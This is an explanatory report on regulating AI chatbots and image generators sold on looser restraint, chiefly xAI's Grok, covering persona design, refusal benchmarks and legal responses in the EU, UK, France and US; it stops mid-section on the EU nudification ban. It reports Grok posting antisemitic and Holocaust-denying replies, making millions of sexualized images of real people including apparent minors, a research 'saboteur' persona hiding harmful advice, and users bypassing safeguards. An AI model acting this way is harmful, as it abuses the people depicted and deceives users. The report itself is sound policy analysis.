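# Regulating AI Products Sold on Looser Behavioral Restraint

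## What it means to sell an AI product on looser restraint

Companies that sell AI chatbots and image generators decide what their products will refuse to say or make. The training, filters, monitoring and access limits they use to do this are their products' safeguards. Safeguards stop harmful requests, but they also irritate paying customers whose requests are harmless, and some companies have found that having fewer safeguards can be a selling point. A product has looser restraint when its limits are fewer or weaker than those of comparable products. A seller can base its whole marketing on that difference, using the product's name, advertising and features, and its executives' public statements.

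Mainstream companies do a mild version of this. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model in March 2026, it advertised fewer refusals as one of the improvements. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), compares the older and newer models' answers to a question about very long-distance archery, and few people would call the change a loss of safety. The older model opened with a long account of what it could not help with, then offered some physics. The newer one went straight to the problem, asking for the bow's draw weight and the arrow's speed.

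Others make a low refusal rate the main attraction. Nous Research, which develops freely downloadable models, calls its Hermes 4 family "neutrally-aligned". The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares Hermes 4 with rivals on a measure where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored 57.1, Grok 4 scored 51.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.34.

A refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, so "looser than comparable products" is an unreliable baseline. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biological research prompts, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. But Opus 4.7 also refused 91.7% of the prompts labeled benign. The rates also depended heavily on how the test was framed. Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0.6% to 86.7% under one alternative framing. A company whose product refuses less than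 Opus 4.7 did here might be reckless, or its product might just be better at distinguishing legitimate requests from dangerous ones.

### Rude tone, adult content and few refusals

Sellers use words like "unfiltered" and "less restricted" for three offers that have little to do with each other.

One form of looser restraint is a rude or irreverent tone. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an "Unhinged" voice mode, which Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX's Problem Now* describes as a combative personality setting. A chatbot with this tone can still refuse to help users make a weapon.

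Another is permission for lawful adult content. Grok's image generator has a "Spicy" mode for this. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the standard Musk gave in March 2026: "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." At least on paper, that standard also sets a limit. Most chatbots limit adult material, and Semafor's *AI chatbot Grok under fire for sexual images* (2026) noted that Musk had sold Grok as the edgier alternative to them.

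The broadest offer is a promise of few refusals on any subject. Venice, which offers access to more than 200 AI models, markets itself as a private and unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT and removes many of the content filters that competitors use. According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), the company has more than 3.5 million registered users and became profitable in early 2026. The service is not literally unrestricted, since Venice says it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity.

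The risks differ accordingly. An abusive tone can hurt or demean the user. The worst danger with adult content is that the product will also make unlawful material, such as sexual images of children or of real people who never agreed to them. A general promise of few refusals also covers every other kind of request, including those for help with fraud and hacking. Sellers have no particular reason to separate these kinds of looser restraint. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns Grok, described "Spicy" and "Unhinged" together in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its 2026 share offering, as modes for more candid or irreverent output. It listed the same "heightened risks" for both, from misinformation to nonconsensual imagery.

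Buyers also confuse the offers. Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok that consumers had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission, and the article's title, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, comes from one of them. Someone who pays for a product because of its reputation for looseness may expect far more than the seller meant to offer.

### How a developer sets tone and safeguards

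A product's persona is the character it presents: its tone, attitudes and apparent values. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, treat it as the result of design choices, from selecting training data to writing the instructions a model receives when it runs. For regulation, it helps to group these choices by how the developer makes them.

The most durable method is training. Most companies disclose little about their training, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a full procedure and tested it with 11 personas on three small open models. They first wrote roughly ten first-person statements describing a character, for example that it is not afraid to tease. A teacher model answered a set of prompts in that character, while the model being trained answered the same prompts in its ordinary voice. Training then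 pushed the model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. Finally, the model wrote 12,000 texts in its new character, some describing itself and some in conversation with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

Standing instructions take much less work. Developers put them in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's first message, telling it, for instance, to be blunt. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon without making a new model, but the effect is less durable. Maiya and colleagues found that their trained personas held up better than prompted ones against attempts to break them. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which personas drifted noticeably within about eight turns of conversation.

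The third method is a mode that the user picks. The mode may change only the system prompt, or the developer may also loosen the filters, which affects what the user gets. One of Grok's two modes sets a personality, while the other permits nudity. OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in the settings, but people don't generally regard that as a safety control.

A product's tone and safeguards can change independently because much of the safeguarding happens outside the persona. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers at which a request can fail. A classifier, a separate program that sorts requests, may block it before it reaches the model, the model may write a refusal, or a filter may stop the answer before it reaches the user. On one set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier in front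 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4%, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. So the classifier, which has no persona, accounted for nearly three quarters of what looked like the model's caution. A company could make Opus 5 swear without changing that classifier.

The middle layer is harder to separate because training shapes both the character and the refusals, but it can be done to some degree. When Maiya and colleagues asked their models where to buy steroids, the sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, but every version they show declined. OpenAI likewise changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant and cut its refusals, while the *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the company's overall approach to safety as "largely the same" as before. But Maiya and colleagues also used the procedure that produced the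 poetic version to train another of their 11 personas, a saboteur that hides harmful advice inside helpful-sounding answers. A developer who wants to change only the manner therefore has to check that nothing else changed.

### Kinds of rule, and the US test for limits on advertising

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in US state legislatures in 2026, 16 of which became law. Rules that affect looser restraint can apply at different points.

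- A claim rule limits what a seller may say or imply about a product. A ban on advertising a chatbot as having "no limits" would be one.
- A design rule governs what the product must or must not do, whatever anyone says about it, such as a requirement that an image generator refuse to undress real people.
- An audience rule governs who may see, buy or use the product. Age limits are the usual form.
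- Liability after harm sets no standard in advance. It lets victims or public authorities sue once something has gone wrong.

The last of these is already in use. In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images, and the core allegation is in the title of Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). The choice of rule matters because a product can pass one and fail another. An honest advertisement for a dangerous image generator doesn't violate a rule against false claims, and an age limit doesn't protect an adult whose photograph someone else uploads.

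In the United States claim rules also face a constitutional obstacle, since the First Amendment protects advertising, though less strongly than it protects political speech. The governing test comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It extended the ban in 1977, when the shortage had eased, as a way to conserve energy. One of the companies sued, lost in the state courts, and won in the Supreme Court. A court applying the test goes through four steps:

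1. Does the advertising concern lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content? If not, the government may simply ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest? "Ineffective or remote support" is not enough.
4. Does the restriction go further than necessary? If a narrower one would serve as well, the broader one fails. The Court relaxed this step in 1989, in *Board of Trustees v. Fox*, to require a reasonable fit rather than the least restrictive rule possible.

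New York's ban passed the first three steps. Nobody had called the advertisements false, conserving energy was clearly a substantial interest, and the Court accepted that advertising raises demand. The ban failed the fourth step because it also prohibited advertising for electrical devices that would have saved energy, and the regulator had not shown that a more limited rule would be inadequate. The Court added that it reviews a complete ban on truthful advertising with special care when the ban serves a goal unrelated to speech, because such a ban can hide the real policy from the public.

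That warning applies directly to AI products. Suppose a legislature allows a chatbot that swears but forbids advertising it. If the advertisements are accurate, the state has to defend the ban at every remaining step of the test, and a court will want to know why the state did not regulate the chatbot instead. The state can much more easily ban an advertisement that promises "no filters" for a product that has several, or one that offers to make illegal images, because both fail at the first step and lose their protection. Courts have since applied the test to products much less safe than electricity. Teaching American History, in its edition of *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission*, points to *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), where the Supreme Court used the test to strike down limits on tobacco advertising near schools. The test does not settle whether rules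 on a chatbot's design are constitutional, because those rules raise the separate question of whether the chatbot's output is protected speech.

European courts also protect advertising, but they generally give legislatures more room to restrict it. EU law regulates an AI system partly according to its intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind, which authorities can infer from promotional material. The Future of Free Speech, an advocacy group, objects that EU rules on AI and online platforms push companies to suppress lawful political content for fear of penalties.

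### What it would mean for a persona to predict incidents

The third step of the *Central Hudson* test requires a real connection between what is restricted and the harm. For a rule about personas, regulators would have to show that products with looser personas have more incidents, meaning documented cases in which an AI product's output or action caused harm or nearly did. But such a correlation could arise in three ways, which require different rules.

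The persona might itself cause worse behavior. A developer that trains or instructs a model to be outrageous might unintentionally make it more likely to give dangerous advice or abuse a vulnerable user. If so, a design rule about personas would reduce harm directly, while a rule about advertising would help only if it led the company to change the product.

Or the marketing might draw riskier users. The model would then behave no worse than its rivals on any given request, but it would receive more bad requests. There is some evidence that users sort themselves this way. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that as the most popular chatbot platforms became stricter, users they had banned looked for services with fewer restrictions. Herald Business relayed a report, citing two former xAI employees, that more than half of Grok's traffic involves adult content. IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI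 Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'* reports that Grok had its record month for downloads after an update that let users virtually undress people in photographs. But that update changed what the product could do as well as its reputation, so it is unclear how much either one drove the downloads. Most adult content is also lawful, so heavy demand for it is weak evidence of dangerous users. Still, if marketing does bring in the risk, claim and audience rules could address much of it.

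Alternatively, the persona may do no harm, and both it and the incidents may result from a company spending little on safety. Such a company might choose a brash persona because it costs little and attracts attention, and skimp on testing to save money too. Former employees described something similar to The Washington Post for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. They said xAI rolled back its guardrails on sexual material to gain users and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. Robbie Torney, who runs AI assessments at the children's media group Common Sense Media, objected that xAI responded to abuse of the feature by putting it behind a paywall instead of removing it, and called that "a business model".

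If the common-cause explanation is right, the persona is a warning sign that can help regulators decide where to inspect. Banning it would be a mistake, because the company would adopt a politer voice and keep underspending on safety, and inspectors would lose the sign. We can't tell from Grok alone which of the three explanations holds, because it has had the persona, the users and the reported neglect all at once. To isolate the persona's effect, researchers would have to change it while keeping the model, safeguards and requests the same. To test whether marketing changes who uses a product, they would have to compare the requests that similar products receive under different advertising. Testing the common-cause explanation requires data on what companies spend on safety, which they rarely publish.

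## Grok: a chatbot marketed as less restricted

When Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, OpenAI and Google had years of head start, so the company used attitude to set its chatbot apart. In its launch announcement that November, xAI said Grok had "a rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Musk contrasted it with rivals he called "woke", and The Washington Post describes it as edgy and occasionally vulgar. At first, Grok differed less from its rivals than the advertising suggested. Early users complained that its political answers sounded a lot like ChatGPT's, and Musk promised to move them closer to neutral. Over the next two years, xAI changed the product to match its marketing.

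### Instructions to be politically incorrect

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok already had its "Unhinged" mode and fewer guardrails than some competitors, and that Musk presented the missing guardrails as part of what made it "maximally truth-seeking". The same article covers an awkward counterexample. Someone at xAI had added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users noticed, because xAI left the prompt open to view. Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer there, said the company had reverted the line at once and that Musk had no part in it. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the prompt. Neither edit gave Grok more freedom to speak. But both showed that one person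 could change how Grok behaved for everyone by typing a few words.

Grok also has an account on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022 and that xAI took over in March 2025. When users tag the account in a post, it replies publicly. In early July 2025, xAI published a new instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. On July 8, the account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction.

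Four days later, xAI published an explanation that bears on whether a persona can cause harm. The company said the underlying language model had not changed, but an update to the software around the account had restored old instructions, which stayed active for about 16 hours. Staff then removed lines one at a time to find which ones had caused the behavior. These included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that with both in place, Grok echoed extremist posts instead of refusing to. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

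If that account is right, a change of persona alone produced the posts, without any change to the model. The account calls for caution because xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text and didn't publish its test results. It also blamed different lines from the published one that outsiders had pointed to. And the instruction to copy a user's tone isn't specific to an edgy persona, since a very agreeable chatbot could be given the same instruction. Some of the trouble persisted after the fix. In November 2025, Grok told French-speaking users that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers.

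### "Spicy" mode and the undressing of real people

xAI next loosened its restrictions on sexual content. According to The Washington Post, in the spring of 2025 the company asked staff who shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual and violent material. Musk was pressing for growth and championed "user active seconds," a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. xAI had told people on several teams to skip sexual material when labeling data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer it had changed that rule, and one worker on the image generator heard that labeling AI-generated nudes was fine.

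In August 2025 the company launched Grok Imagine, the image and video generator with the "Spicy" mode. TechSpot also gives August, though some later reports date the mode to a November update. The mode's name accurately described the change in the product. A journalist at The Verge who tried it in its first days got topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. That August, the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general to investigate. They argued that a tool for making nude videos of invented people can also make nude videos resembling a real person, and they criticized its age check.

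The worker on the image generator told The Washington Post that users had been asking Grok to "undress" people since the spring, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. In December xAI built its editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a picture. A user only had to reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok and type a request such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered photograph in the same thread, where the person pictured and their followers could see it.

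The practice spread in late December and surged on December 31, when Musk shared two Grok images, one of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

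The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes one of the people affected, a 23-year-old student who woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had altered a picture of her and her boyfriend at a bar. One had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no answer. When she reported a different post by one of the users, X found no violation of its rules.

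None of this required "Spicy" mode, but officials still linked it to the mode. When asked about childlike sexual images, a European Commission spokesperson brought up the mode and said, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." Officials were treating the name as evidence of the company's attitude, even when discussing a feature the name did not describe.

### What the counts measured

Four groups counted the images independently, and headline writers often mixed up their results. The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Bouchaud (2026) did a similar study, *Grok Unleashed*, for the research group AI Forensics a little earlier. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, produced the hourly estimate in the Bloomberg story.

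| Who counted | Images examined | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random 20,000 of about 4.6 million, Dec 29–Jan 8 | Sexual position, revealing clothing (including swimwear), or fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million; 101 likely children, or about 23,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, Jan 1–7 | Images of women that an AI model judged sexual | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
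| Oh | The account's posts over 24 hours, Jan 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, Dec 25–Jan 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%; 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's table, in which 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images counted as sexualized. Multiplying that share by the total number of images gives just over three million. With a share this large, chance could move the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images, each representing about 231 in the total. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

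Misclassified images could affect the CCDH's estimate more than chance. The CCDH used AI to help classify the images, and nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered photograph. Bouchaud's study gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on definitions. A Google model classified 2% of the images in that study, around 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Most were not sexual. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with the CCDH's 0.5%, though most of the period Bouchaud studied was before the surge.

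The figure of 23,000 is therefore an estimate of images that appear to sexualize children, not a count of images that a court or the police have found illegal. Some later accounts, including *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), give it as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images generated, which the sample can't support. The CCDH's figure of three million is similarly limited because its definition includes swimwear and doesn't depend on consent, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count.

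Oh's estimate includes a comparison with the other top five websites for such material, which averaged 79 new images an hour over the same day. Grok's account was producing about 85 times as many. But a site that specializes in fake nudes probably posts more explicit images than Grok's bikini images, and apps that undress people usually deliver the results privately, so they can't be counted. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. If that share comes from the same collection, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the New York Times figures imply an average of about 20,000. So Oh either sampled a day with below-average output or missed many of the images, and the estimate of 6,700 sexualized images an hour may be too low.

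Indicator reported a much smaller estimate from the detection company Copyleaks, which found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the stream it watched on December 31 and called that conservative. Oh's figure works out to more than 100 a minute. Copyleaks counted only images that were both sexualized and nonconsensual, in a limited stream, on a day when the surge was just beginning.

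All four studies in the table covered only public images, so they left out what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, reported that people had used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such images people have made.

### The fixes and how far they worked

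X first responded by limiting image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this to January 8 and say the number of images fell significantly. But The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) found that people without subscriptions could still edit images. A timeline by Futurism notes that subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in images, and that Grok's website still made graphic sexual images for free.

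On January 14, X went further and barred everyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The companies promised to block such images made by other means, including the app, only in places where they are illegal. The Washington Post found that US users could still make them in the app, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported the same problem a week after the announcement.

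xAI also started recruiting for its safety team, advertising for someone to build systems that detect abusive content. Months later, leaks remained. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. So the restrictions ended the mass public spectacle on X within about two weeks, without ending the production of such images.

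### The European Union and the duty to assess risks

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, such a platform must assess the "systemic risks" that come from its service and related systems. The law lists several kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
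- damage to elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to minors and to people's health

The platform must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit. It must also assess the risks again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A platform can break the law by launching a risky feature without first assessing the risk, even though the law doesn't specify which images an AI tool may make.

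X appears not to have assessed Grok's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material is a "highly adversarial area", but rated its spread as a low risk because X had controls in place. X could argue that the duty to assess risks covers the platform and that a chatbot is a different service. Vergnolle answers that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a system related to it, and that the law covers both. Vergnolle's reading seems the stronger one for the account that posts images in X's threads, but it is more open to dispute for the standalone app.

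The Commission opened its case on January 26, 2026, and had not decided it by early December. Meanwhile, the EU passed a separate ban on AI systems that digitally undress people. Vergnolle questions whether passing a new rule was a better use of effort than enforcing the old one.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is investigating under privacy law. It supervises X's use of personal data across the EU because X's European company is in Dublin. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether that company had a lawful basis for processing Europeans' photographs in this way, and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. An earlier inquiry, opened in April 2025, concerns the use of public posts to train Grok.

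### The United Kingdom and its gap for chatbots

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to block a site. In February and March it ran what Digital Policy Alert describes as a behavioral audit, in which researchers tested X and Grok through Ofcom-controlled accounts.

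The case is still open but narrower than it was. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, says that accounts without a completed age check could, in certain circumstances, access pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from pornography without making a finding. It is still examining whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision.

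Ofcom could not bring the same case against xAI. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the Act regulates services where users meet each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the bot, the bot doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot makes. An image created without searching the internet is generally covered only if users can share it with each other on the service or if it is pornographic. If it is pornographic, the provider must check users' ages.

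If Grok posts an undressed picture of someone in a thread on X, X has legal duties concerning that picture. If the standalone app makes the same picture for one user, Ofcom can ask whether that user was an adult, but it can't act on the creation of an illegal image. The user is more restricted, because since February 6, 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, covers part of the gap in Ofcom's powers. In February it opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards.

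That month the British government proposed to close the gap by amending a crime bill then before Parliament to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This design rule would require providers of standalone chatbots to assess and reduce the risk of illegal output, whether or not anyone could share it.

### The French criminal case

French prosecutors have gone furthest. They opened an inquiry into X in 2025 over suspicions about its algorithms and data, and later extended it to Grok's Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. They summoned Musk for questioning on April 20, 2026, but he did not appear. On May 6 the Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's public prosecutor, handed the case to investigating judges with a list of nine suspected offenses. These include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, spreading nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and denying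 crimes against humanity through Grok. Most of the others concern data and the running of the platform.

The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Under French law, this step makes someone a suspect in the judges' inquiry but is well short of a conviction. If those named ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August, a deputy prosecutor, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book about to be published, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

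The prosecutors also wrote to the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, suggesting that someone may have staged the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a planned share listing (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Justice Department had refused to help the French investigation. If the prosecutors are right, Grok's positioning could amount to a financial crime. Their theory remains a suspicion, and the company may simply have welcomed the attention once it came, which would also fit the known facts.

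### Blocks in Asia and lawsuits in the United States

Indonesia and Malaysia were the fastest to act. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia the next day. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X introduced its new restrictions, and Indonesia did so on February 1, on condition that X kept its promises. The blocks seem to have secured commitments quickly, though X was under pressure from many governments at once.

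In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing the images. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. Their complaints are the closest any official has come to treating looser restraint itself as the wrongdoing. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), a summary of a Wired article, reports that the states accuse the companies of choosing weak safeguards to draw users to a lagging product. Virginia alleges that the companies saw a market opportunity in sexualized images of real people, including children.

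The complaints cite internal safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and said that the words "teenage" and "girl" don't necessarily mean a minor. They also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, which could not act on 90% of them. The companies have yet to answer these allegations at trial.

Private lawsuits against xAI began earlier. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and whom Grok depicted in dental floss, sued the company in January. xAI then sued her, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas. Other plaintiffs accuse xAI of omitting "industry-standard guardrails" and, in one case, of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. According to Clubic, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its share offering documents.

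A central question in the American cases is whether Grok is covered by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specializes in online sex crimes, argues that it isn't, because Grok makes the image itself. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing intimate deepfakes a crime and requires platforms to remove them on request, but the removal duty began only in May 2026 and applies only after an image is public.

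### Musk's defense

Musk mainly argues that users are responsible for what they make with Grok. He wrote on X that anyone who uses it to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads such content. xAI has acted on this at least once, suing a user in July 2026 whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported. Musk also said that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" sometimes defeats it, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. He said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and he called the accusations in the French case politically motivated.

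Some of this deserves weight. People did type the requests, and many of them knew they were humiliating someone. A bikini picture of an adult is legal in many places, and most of what the CCDH counted could be of that kind. Musk also sincerely disagrees with his critics about how much a company should prevent. According to The Decoder, a former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Many people who find Grok distasteful would still agree that other chatbots refuse too much.

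The claim about hacking is much weaker. Bouchaud lists requests that Grok fulfilled on photographs of teenagers, and they are plain instructions, including one for a bikini, that required no trick. If the employee's estimate is roughly right, Grok complied with about 90% of undressing requests, which can't be an occasional bug. Musk's denial about minors was also narrower than the accusation. He denied naked images, but the CCDH had counted sexualized ones, so both statements could be true.

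### Which cause mattered most

Grok had an edgy persona, an image editor, a public outlet and very few safety staff, and critics have blamed each of them.

The image editor was necessary, but it doesn't fully explain what happened in January, because rivals had editors too. Grok's editor differed in doing what users asked, whereas ChatGPT declined when Bloomberg asked it to put real people in sexualized clothing. But Grok's editor had been complying with such requests since the spring of 2025, apparently without anything on the scale of January. Obscurity doesn't explain the delay, since one post about it in June drew more than 27 million views.

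The big change in December was the link to X. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told The Washington Post that building the tools into X let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. In Bouchaud's data, 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok for any purpose came from someone other than the author of the original post. Strangers could alter a photograph in replies its owner could see, and every result showed other users the method. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that the problem of nonconsensual AI images on X extends far beyond Grok. Researchers could count only public images, so their data were bound to make public posting look important.

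xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. But that team's job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so it isn't clear that more staff would have stopped the bikini pictures. Separate safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images of children and celebrities. They also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI, and X's filters looked for copies of known abuse images, which a newly altered photograph doesn't match. Three senior people responsible for safety and model behavior announced their departures in early December, just before the surge. Still, managers released the feature despite the warnings, which points to a decision more than to a shortage of staff.

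Grok's persona played a different role in each of the two big incidents. In July 2025 the instructions about attitude apparently caused the antisemitic posts directly. In January 2026 Grok's manner had little to do with the editor's removal of clothes from photographs. A polite Grok with the same editor, permissions and place on X would probably have made the same kinds of images, though perhaps for fewer people without the marketing. Musk had spent two years telling people that Grok would do what others refused, and he joined in the bikini jokes himself on the day that use took off. He also gained from it, at least briefly, as Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December.

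## The EU ban on AI systems that undress people

Small "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude, had been spreading in Europe for years before Grok did something similar. None of them drew as much public attention as Grok, according to Köver (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 to approve a package of changes to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The package became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds two points to Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. Both points have applied since December 2, 2026.

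Point (ba) bans selling, launching or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent and whether or not the child is real. The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or, for a larger company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

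### Which images count

The ban covers less than the public argument about Grok did. EU laws open with recitals, which are numbered explanations that guide courts but don't bind them. Recital 12 of the regulation lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts don't show. So if a user asks an image editor to put a stranger in a bikini, the result usually falls outside the ban, however humiliating it is, while a picture of the stranger wearing only dental floss probably falls inside it.

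Point (bb) also does not cover most swimwear pictures of teenagers, because it uses the definition in a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. That definition requires sexually explicit conduct or a depiction of sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes.

Recital 12 also excludes from the ban invented adults, cartoonish bodies, and clothes try-on apps and medical imaging where the person has consented. Under Article 5(1b), a system may brighten or crop an existing nude image if it doesn't reveal more of the person or change the sexual activity shown. The European Union relies on these limits in recital 14 to defend the ban as a proportionate restriction on free expression.

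### When a provider or a user breaks the ban

Almost any capable image generator can draw a naked body if nobody stops it, so a ban on every system that could produce the material would cover most of the market. Article 5(1a) prevents this. It applies the ban to a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, only if the system fails one of two tests:

- **Purpose test:** making the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
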